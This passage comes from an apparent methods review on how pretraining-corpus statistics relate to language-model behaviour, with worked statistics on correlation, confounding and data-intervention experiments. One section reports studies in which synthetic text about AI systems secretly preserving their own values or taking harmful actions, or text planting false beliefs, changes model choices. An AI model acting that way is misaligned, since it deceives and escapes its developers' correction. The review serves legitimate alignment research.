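| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
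| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if post-training had no effect. All four exceed 0.25, so no single comparison shows an effect. This is not evidence that post-training had no effect, especially when the average change is +373%. Mahapatra gives an overall p-value of 0.47, which is the average of the four rather than the result of testing them together.

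These comparisons were unlikely to detect even a large effect, because a few features dominate the averages. Headers alone account for 84% of the OLMo assistant's total. If Mahapatra compared the 24 features with a standard t-test, an increase in only one would give a p-value of 0.33, whether that feature became ten or a thousand times as common. A larger increase raises both the average and its uncertainty by the same proportion.

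Four pairs are also too few for a simple test of direction. Even if all four had increased, the probability of all four moving the same way by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With Eberstadt's eight pairs, it is 0.0078. The Mistral comparison is not a true pair, because it uses version 0.3 of the base model and version 0.2 of the assistant.

Mahapatra's results suggest that post-training is not the only cause, since the highest ratio for "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a Llama 3.1 base model came closest overall to human style when models continued human texts.

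One of the pairs that Mahapatra tested also provides direct evidence of an effect. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Llama 3.2 3B base model and assistant the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the assistant used it 51.4 times per million. The exact increase is uncertain, because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses. But the assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the original second halves.

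## Correlating corpus counts with model behaviour

After obtaining a count from the corpus and a matching measurement of the model, researchers usually check whether the two are correlated, which requires more than one case. For example, a researcher could use data on 200 dams to check whether the chatbot calls a dam unsafe more often when a larger share of the corpus's pages about that dam call it unsafe.

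The standard measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. To calculate it, the researcher subtracts each list's mean from its entries and takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means there is no linear trend.

### Facts and how often the corpus states them

Counts predict behaviour best for simple facts and skills. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurs in the Pile. They then gave multiplication questions to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. On addition,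 it answered 88.2% correctly and the gap was 16.8 points.

Frequency may not fully explain these gaps. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. A number's size is therefore a possible confounder, a factor that affects both its count in the corpus and the model's behaviour.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents instead of words. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents in the corpus mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

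These counts are rough. The team read one matched document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, it mattered that both names appeared in the same document. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either name alone did not correlate with accuracy.

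Questions about rare facts might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues checked how well people answered them. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, where the models did worst. The team also retrained a smaller model without the supporting documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy fell most on questions that had many such documents in the original training data, so at least part of the correlation is causal.

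Later work found a similar pattern inside models. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether one simple formula could turn the list s for a subject, such as Miles Davis, into the list o for the matching object, such as the trumpet:

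o ≈ W × s + b

W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and both are the same for every musician. If the formula works, the model represents the relation linearly. To score each relation, the team used the formula to edit a subject's list of numbers and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example from Miles Davis's trumpet to another musician's guitar.

Across relations such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in training. It correlated less with mentions of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. At every stage of pretraining examined, an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters had nearly perfect scores for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for an OLMo model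 with 1 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues counted pairs in the sequences used for training, so the counts measure how often each model was trained on a pair, not just whether the pair was in the corpus.

### From groups of facts to single facts

Corpus counts can correlate strongly with accuracy across groups of facts and still predict poorly whether a model will get an individual fact right. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The probability of a correct answer correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of the number of documents that mention both the subject and the object. That probability describes groups of facts, because the model gets each individual fact either right or wrong.

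Suppose a researcher sorts facts into four groups of equal size, where the facts in each group appear ten times as often in the corpus as those in the group before, and the model recalls 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of them. The correlation between log count and recall rate across the groups is exactly 1. But because the model recalls more than half the facts in every group, the best guess for any fact is that the model recalls it, whatever its count, and that guess is wrong for 25% of the facts.

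Liu and colleagues tested whether document counts could predict a model's recall of individual facts. For each language, they chose the count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. Accuracy ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English, a threshold of 108 documents gave 82% accuracy, but the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have been almost as accurate.

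Counts in one language can also miss facts that a model learned from another. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts whose counts were below the threshold, almost a third of the total. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to documents that state the same facts in English. This transfer between languages was limited and mostly involved relations between named entities.

### Word frequencies and test scores

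The same approach can compare whole corpora. Kim and colleagues, who found that models do better on tests whose word frequencies resemble those of their training corpus, measured the resemblance with a quantity called cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the words in the test, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum covers every word in the test. A word that makes up 10% of the test contributes about 1 bit if it makes up 0.1% of the corpus, but only 0.66 bits if it makes up 1%. Cross-entropy is therefore low when the words that are common in the test are also common in the corpus.

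For models with 3.36 billion parameters, this measure correctly ranked three training corpora by accuracy on each of eight tests. C4 had lower cross-entropy than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and PIQA, and models trained on it did better on both, although C4 is older and many researchers consider it lower in quality.

Kim and colleagues also trained 16 smaller models on random subsets of four corpora, but subsets of the same corpus had almost the same cross-entropy and similar accuracy, so the 16 results provide little more than four independent data points. The corpora also differ in genre and filtering. For these reasons, the team treated the comparison between corpora as showing an association, and then selected different documents from within a single corpus.

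### Facts that appear only once

Instead of correlating counts with errors, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum error rate from a count. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It uses the singleton rate:

singleton rate = statements about people who appear only once / all statements

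Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, with one statement for each of 200 people and ten for each of 80 others. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though 200 of the 280 people (71%) appear only once.

The link to errors comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the statements so far are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people who have not yet appeared. A model has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing one of these people's birthdays correctly. It could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but pretraining favours a calibrated model, which roughly means one that gives confident answers about as often as the training text does. Such a model will guess, and about 20% of its answers will be wrong.

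The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million statements and δ = 0, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With a million statements it is 8%. With 10,000, the correction that depends on N is 0.90, which is larger than the singleton rate, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

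This error rate assumes that questions mention people in the same proportions as the training text. Users who ask mainly about obscure people should expect more errors. The theorem also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that post-training can make a model less calibrated, and that a model can avoid these errors altogether by admitting ignorance whenever it is unsure.

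Models also make mistakes about facts they can recall. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that distinguished them. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked separately about the relevant facts.

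Hu and colleagues suggest that a common association can outweigh a rarer but decisive detail. For example, a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may lead a model to choose Einstein, because so much text links Einstein with that theory. Outsiders cannot count such associations in the training data of GPT, Gemini or Claude, so for these models the role of frequency remains an assumption. If the explanation is right, a researcher has to count the documents that support the most tempting wrong answer as well as those that support the correct one.

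### When text and reality differ

People write about unusual things more than ordinary ones, a tendency that researchers call reporting bias. Someone might mention that a banana is green but see no need to say that another is yellow. Corpus counts may therefore make green bananas seem more common than they are.

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether models reproduce this bias. They collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours associated with those objects in text and the colours predicted by language models. The models' predictions correlated more strongly with the text than with people's judgements. Models that were also trained on images were less affected.

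A corpus count can therefore predict a model's answers well and still misrepresent the world. Dams are a likely example, because news outlets rarely report that a dam has passed its inspection. If 90% of a corpus's articles about dam inspections report serious defects, a model trained on it might greatly overestimate how many dams have them.

The colour experiment is informative because the text and people's judgements differ. If they agreed, a model that matched one would match the other, and the correlation could not show which one the model's answers follow. Studies of opinions face the same difficulty.

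### Eight policy issues

Ceron and colleagues compared the stance scores of training sets with those of the models trained on them, using the eight policy issues described earlier. The table shows the correlation for each pair.

| Model | Training set | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
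| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference tuning | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 final assistant | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, which is the paper's main result. Five of the seven correlations come from successive versions of OLMo 3, so the seven are not independent tests. The correlation for Pythia is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

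The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each issue. Falcon's correlation happens to equal the average, so its interval shows how uncertain a correlation of 0.88 is. The usual method first converts r to a quantity z, whose sampling error is easier to describe:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The Fisher transformation of r = 0.88 gives z = 1.376. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of points, so with eight points it is 1/√5, or 0.447. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 0.499 to 2.252, which converts back to correlations from 0.46 to 0.98. This interval includes both a moderate correlation and an almost perfect one, although the paper describes such intervals as tight.

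Classifying more documents would make each stance score more precise, but it would not add data points to the correlation. With 80 issues instead of eight, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.82 to 0.92.

The intervals for OLMo 3 also overlap almost completely. Ceron and colleagues suggest that the correlation is highest for the example conversations because their stances are clearer than those of the pretraining text. With eight data points, the difference between 0.96 and 0.92 could easily be due to chance.

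### How the wording of the issues raises the correlation

Part of the correlation comes from how the researchers worded the issues. Support is the left-leaning position on four of them, such as expanded social welfare, and the right-leaning position on the other four, such as law and order. Any corpus or model that leans left on all eight issues therefore has positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest.

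To see how much this matters, suppose a model leans left by the same amount on every issue, scoring 0.5 on four and −0.5 on the other four. The size of its scores does not vary with how strongly the corpus leans on each issue. Yet its scores correlate at 0.91 with those calculated earlier for RefinedWeb, higher than the correlation for Falcon, which was actually trained on RefinedWeb. Replacing 0.5 with any other positive number gives the same correlation.

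So a correlation of 0.88 shows mainly that the corpus and the model both lean left. A researcher can test whether they lean furthest left on the same issues by reversing the signs of four scores, so that a positive score always means left. The imaginary model would then have the same score on every issue, so its scores could not correlate with anything. Any correlation that remained for a real model would reflect differences between issues.

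### A model also matches corpora it never trained on

Even a precise correlation would not show that the model's own corpus was responsible, because the corpora are so similar. The stance scores of the Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997, and the average correlation across all pairs of the four pretraining and midtraining sets is 0.96.

If a model matches one corpus and that corpus matches another, the model must also match the other to some extent. Call the model's own corpus A and the other one B. Then:

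r(model, B) ≥ r(model, A) × r(A, B) − √((1 − r(model, A)²) × (1 − r(A, B)²))

The OLMo 3 base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3. If another corpus correlates at 0.96 with Dolma 3, the formula gives a minimum correlation of 0.883 − 0.110, or 0.77, between that corpus and OLMo 3, even if the model never trained on any of the corpus's text.

This is because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, after subtracting each list's mean. A correlation of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees, and 0.96 to 16 degrees. The model and the other corpus can therefore be at most 39 degrees apart, so their correlation is at least about 0.77. Among the actual corpora, Dolma 3 correlates at 0.956 with RefinedWeb and 0.953 with the Pile, so the model's correlation with each of those two must be at least 0.76.

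Falcon correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, so its correlation with the Pile must be at least 0.84. Pythia, which did train on the Pile, correlates with it at only 0.66. Anyone using these correlations to infer training data would pick Falcon over Pythia as the model trained on the Pile.

The problem also applies to facts, not just opinions. Kandpal and colleagues counted the supporting documents for trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora. If Dante is better documented than a minor poet in one large collection of English text, he almost certainly is in the others. The number of copies of an exact sentence varies much more. Nik Khah found a correlation of 0.15 between two corpora.

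### Comparing issues on which corpora differ

To single out the training corpus, a researcher has to look at where corpora disagree. For each issue, the researcher calculates two differences:

corpus difference = Dolma 3's score − RefinedWeb's score

model difference = OLMo 3's score − Falcon's score

If the training corpus affects model behaviour, corpus differences and model differences should tend to have the same sign, and large corpus differences should go with large model differences. Subtraction removes anything that shifts both corpora equally or both models equally.

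In tests by Ceron and colleagues, the Pile and RefinedWeb each differ significantly from both Dolma 3 and Dolmino on open foreign policy and liberal economic policy. None of these pairs differ significantly on law and order or restrictive financial policy, so those two issues cannot help tell these corpora apart.

Two or three broad issues are still too few for a convincing test. A better test would use many narrow disputes on which the majority view in one corpus is the opposite of that in another. Suppose a researcher found 100 dams that most relevant pages describe as safe in one corpus and unsafe in the other. A model that picked sides at random would agree with its own corpus on about 50. Agreement on 65 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The models also differ in size and design, but those differences could produce the same result only if they happened to push each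 model towards its own corpus's majority view on dam after dam.

### Confounders and causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. For the newspaper's reports on the dam, a simple graph has two routes from public opinion to the chatbot:

- public opinion → the newspaper's articles → the chatbot's answers
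- public opinion → other websites and post-training data → the chatbot's answers

If most local people believe the dam is unsafe, the newspaper will probably print more articles about the danger. Other websites will also discuss it, and some of the people who write or rate example answers for the developer may share the belief. The number of articles will then correlate with the chatbot's answers even if the articles have no effect. Fame can confound counts of facts in the same way. The more famous a poet is, the more documents mention the poet's birthplace, and the more other text there is from which a model could infer it.

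One way to check for a confounder, such as public opinion, is to measure it. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares models' political leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on topics such as abortion and voting rights, with their training data and with public opinion surveys. According to Ceron and colleagues, the researchers found relevant documents by searching the corpora for terms related to each case. The models' leanings strongly reflected those of the documents but did not correlate strongly with the surveys. If public opinion had shaped both the documents and the models' answers, the answers should have matched the surveys too.

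This result makes public opinion a less likely explanation but does not exclude it. With 32 cases, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.35. Surveys also do not capture the opinions of the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who write much of the online text about court cases. Their views appear in every large web corpus, so they could make a model resemble one corpus even if it was trained on another.

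When a researcher can measure the confounder for every item, the standard remedy is to compare items with similar values of it. In the hypothetical example below, a chatbot answers a question about each of 400 dams, half of which the newspaper has covered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dams | Covered by the newspaper | Not covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known (200) | 90% of 160 | 80% of 40 | 10 points |
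| Obscure (200) | 30% of 40 | 20% of 160 | 10 points |
| All (400) | 78% of 200 | 32% of 200 | 46 points |

The overall difference of 46 points is large mainly because the newspaper covers well-known dams more often. Among dams that are equally well known, coverage makes a difference of only 10 points. The general formula is called back-door adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

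Y is a correct answer, X is newspaper coverage and Z is fame. The term do(X) means that someone sets X instead of observing it. Half the dams are well known, so with coverage the formula gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%, or 60%. Without coverage it gives 50%.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real effect. If the newspaper's articles prompted other websites to write about a dam, the articles influenced the model partly through those websites. Comparing only dams with equal coverage elsewhere would remove that part of the effect.

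### Estimating effects without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied this method to 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They drew a causal graph of how facts, sentence patterns and word counts affect a prediction, and used it to choose which factors to adjust for. They also asked whether a model completes a sentence about Paris with "France" just because the two words often appear together, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

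For each subject, the researchers compared the two terms that appeared with it most often in the training text, keeping the sentence pattern the same. Using the same subject for both terms removes the effect of how well known it is. The researchers also sorted the counts into five ranges and adjusted for range. Because "France" is often the right answer, they included sentences for which it is wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___".

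For the smaller of the two original BERT models, being the most frequent co-occurring word made a candidate 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer. Untrained versions of the same models, with random parameters, showed almost no effect. Across 25 further BERT models, the effect varied greatly by type of fact, averaging 58 points for capital cities but close to zero for people's occupations.

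The training data alone did not determine the size of the effect. Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model of a related design, on the same text as BERT, and the effect was only 5.8 points. RoBERTa relied more on which word most often follows a given sentence pattern, an effect of 16.6 points compared with 12.4 for BERT. The researchers suggest the reason may be an additional training task that BERT had and RoBERTa did not. An effect measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same corpus.

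The adjustment for counts is also coarse, because its highest range includes every count above 1,000. "Paris" and "France" occur together 31,535 times, about ten times as often as "Paris" and "Germany" (3,042), yet both pairs fall into that range.

The method's most important assumption is that the researchers have measured every factor that affects both the count and the prediction. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. They left for future work a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result.

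The assumption is harder to defend for opinions than for capital cities, because public opinion, news coverage and the choices of people who write post-training data are all hard to measure. Eight policy issues are also too few for this kind of adjustment. Splitting them by popularity would leave only about four in each group, barely enough for the interval method above, which requires more than three.

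## Changing the training data to test for cause

An experiment can rule out even unmeasured confounders, because the researcher decides which text a model trains on. If two models differ only in whether they trained on a newspaper's articles about a dam, public opinion's influence on the rest of their training data cannot explain a difference in their answers, because that data is the same for both.

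The table shows four designs, roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Design | What the researcher compares | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Models trained on corpora that differ in one respect | A full training run per condition | Few can afford it except with small models |
| Continued pretraining | A finished model with and without further training on added text | A small fraction of a full run | The added text comes last and in concentrated form |
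| Removing text | Models trained with and without certain documents | Usually a full run per set of documents | Other documents may contain the same information |
| Estimating influence | Predicted effects of each document, without retraining | A pass or more over the training data | The predictions often disagree with retraining |

### Choosing the comparison text

Suppose a researcher adds to a model's training data 1,000 articles that call a dam unsafe, and the share of the model's answers calling it unsafe rises from 20% to 50%. Part of the rise may come from the topic. Articles about the dam's history and construction might have raised the share to 35%, because a model trained on more information about the dam gives fewer vague answers. The viewpoint would then account for only 15 of the 30 percentage points. To separate the two effects, the researcher needs to train another model on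 the same amount of text about the dam, written in a similar style but taking no position on its safety.

Matching the amount of text across conditions matters because added text either lengthens training or displaces other text. Even two models trained on the same data differ, because each starts from random parameters and is usually trained on the documents in a random order. Repeating each condition with several random seeds shows how large these differences are, but it multiplies the compute required.

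*Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, varies several things at once. Its main experiment has eight models, covering every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data, with and without inserted passages. This gives four pairs of models that differ only in the inserted passages. Comparing the pairs shows whether the effect of the passages depends on model size or on the amount of other training text.

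### Text about AI and the choices models make

Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models more likely to choose similar actions. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The main experiment had four conditions:

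- **Ordinary data**, with whatever the web text contained about AI.
- **Filtered data**, without most documents about AI. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeats of other documents took its place.
- **Added misalignment text**, which was ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system chooses a harmful action.
- **Added alignment text**, which was ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which the AI system chooses the acceptable action.

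The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' values or secretly preserve its own. For 2,671 of the questions, the team had generated synthetic documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 had no matching documents.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last two rows come from additional models that received misalignment text only late in training.

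| Training data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Alignment text throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misalignment text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misalignment text in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 46% |

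The alignment text had a large effect, even on unmatched questions. The two kinds of synthetic document cover the same situations in nearly equal numbers, so each serves as a comparison for the other. The difference between 51% and 9% is therefore good evidence that the choices described in the documents matter, not just their topic.

The misalignment text on its own had a much weaker effect when the model saw it throughout training. It raised the rate by 6 points on matched questions and had no effect on the others. None of the main conditions added neutral documents about the same situations, so even the 6-point increase could come from the topic rather than the misalignment.

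Guessing would give 50% on these questions, so scores of 45% and 51% are hard to interpret. The model trained on ordinary data also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this bias pulls a model's score towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% with ordinary data and 31% with filtered data could come from the filtered model's weaker position bias.

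The team trained one model per condition, so the study's error bars reflect variation between question wordings but not between training runs. Differences between runs are unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%, but they could plausibly explain a difference of 6 points.

### When more text leads to less of the behaviour

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, the model with misalignment text throughout chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary data. The gap was wider when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless (21% against 34%). On unmatched questions without that instruction, the rates were 19% and 29%.

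Anyone who had counted the misalignment text in the two corpora would have predicted the opposite order. The late-training results also contradict the rule that more misalignment text leads to more misaligned behaviour. One model received misalignment text only in midtraining, about 500 million tokens of it. Another received the same midtraining text plus 5 billion tokens earlier, eleven times as much in total. The model that received more chose the misaligned action less often, both before post-training (51% against 67%) and after it (27% against 45%).

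Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so rare concepts share dimensions with unrelated ones. If the model sees more examples of a concept, it may represent it more separately from others. Later training can then suppress the concept without disturbing much else.

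Li and colleagues tested this idea with toxic language. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's data. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers away from a chosen concept as it writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text the models wrote in response to a standard set of prompts.

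| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Adding 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. With steering, the benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher proportions. Simple classifiers also recognised toxic text more accurately from the internal numbers of a model trained with 4chan posts, as the explanation predicts.

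The experiment does not isolate toxicity, because 4chan posts also differ from C4 in topic, slang and format. Polite posts from a similar forum would have been a useful comparison.

The explanation also covers only part of what Tice and colleagues found. It can account for the fall after post-training, but not for the gap between 51% and 67%, which was already there in the base models. The team could not explain why the rate dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining in the model that had seen misalignment text throughout, even though the share of such text in its data had not changed. Misalignment text added late left the models worse than the baseline even after post-training, so predictions need to account for when the model sees the text.

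### How the effect grows with the number of documents

Even when more text produces more of a behaviour, each extra document usually adds less than the one before. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter assistant. They trained it on synthetic documents about 40 false facts, with a tag stating the fact before each document. They then put 80 other false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them as if they were its own knowledge, without mentioning the tag.

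| Documents per fact | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.32 |

The paper's text gives 0.08 as the rate for one document per fact, but its table shows that 0.08 is the rate before training. The first document for each fact added 13 percentage points, the next 99 added 7, and the next 400 added 4. The last increase may be due to chance, because each rate comes from 640 answers and the standard error of the difference is therefore at least 2.6 points.

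The model had never trained on the 80 test facts, so the curve measures how readily it learned to accept whatever the tag stated. This only indirectly indicates how many articles would convince a model that a dam is unsafe.

Adding more facts raised the belief rate more than adding more documents about each fact. With 100 documents per fact, the belief rate was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The 100-fact run used 10,000 documents, half as many as the run with 500 documents on each of 40 facts, but its belief rate was twice as high. These two runs used different test sets, so the comparison is approximate.

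A researcher who tests only two amounts of text cannot see a curve like this and might wrongly assume that half the text would have half the effect. Some behaviours also depend on a small, fixed number of documents, regardless of corpus size.

### Continued pretraining on added text

Continued pretraining trains an already trained model further on the text of interest. Tice and colleagues used this method for the short final stage of their experiment. That stage used 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. Repeating earlier data helps keep a model from losing other abilities. If each token took as much compute as before, the stage took about 36 GPU-hours instead of 20,000.

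Continued pretraining tends to exaggerate the effect of a text, because the model is trained on it last and in concentrated form. In that final stage, misalignment text produced a rate of 74% on matched questions, compared with 1% for alignment text. The method can show that a text is able to change a model's behaviour, but not that it did so when scattered through a corpus hundreds of times larger.

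Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used this design in an early political experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six collections of similar size, with left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news outlets and Reddit. They continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection, then gave the models the 62 statements of the political compass test, which scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

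Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which shifted RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other changes were small. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text by 0.64. Training on more text for longer did not push the scores to the extremes.

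Comparing left-wing and right-wing Reddit posts holds the website constant, though the two groups may discuss different subjects. The centrist Reddit collection is a weaker control because it came from forums that were not about politics, so it differs in topic as well as viewpoint. Researchers have since used continued pretraining on Chinese state media.

Many experiments now add synthetic documents to a finished assistant, because adding them to the base model would mean repeating the post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that this shortcut has side effects. An assistant with 14 billion parameters gave a 3% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, was real. After training on documents about a made-up setting, it gave 53%. If such a model also changed its answers about a dam, the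 cause might be general damage to its ability to tell true from false. A researcher can check for this by also asking about unrelated subjects.

Nutter and colleagues propose a method called grafting, which trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting change to the finished assistant:

grafted assistant = finished assistant + (base model after the documents − original base model)

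Each term is a list of parameter values, so this is ordinary addition and subtraction. The grafted version of the same assistant assigned the Tyrell Corporation a probability of 18%. In an experiment that included a full midtraining and post-training run, the grafted model came closer to that run's result than the shortcut did. But grafting can weaken the intended change. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the average score for the target behaviour was 43 out of 100 with grafting and 75 with the shortcut.

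### Removing text

Adding articles about a dam to the training data can show that they are enough to change a model's answers. To find out whether the model would have behaved differently without them, a researcher has to remove them and train again. A suitable control is a model trained with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead.

Removing everything relevant is difficult. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Each fact linked two names that appeared together at least ten times. The model knew 20.5% of the facts, about 660. The team then removed every sentence that mentioned both names in any of these known facts. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone. A new model trained on the remaining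 text still scored 17.3%.

The small net change combines larger losses and gains. The second model got 261 facts wrong that the first had got right, about 40% of the total, but it also got more than 150 right that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw also made the model less likely to give Warsaw as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Random variation could have contributed too, since the team trained each model only once, with the data in a different order.

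The facts that survived may have come from sentences that used other names for the same places, or the model may have inferred them from related text. Likewise, if removing a newspaper's articles leaves a model's answers about the dam unchanged, the articles were not necessary for those answers, but they might still have been sufficient.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a model once for every document in a corpus is impossible in practice, so researchers try to calculate the result from the model's gradients. The gradient for a text gives, for each parameter, how much the model's loss on that text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) would change if the parameter increased slightly. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, adjustments that improved the model's predictions of the document also made the answer more likely.

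Influence functions turn this idea into a score for the effect of a document z on an answer q:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

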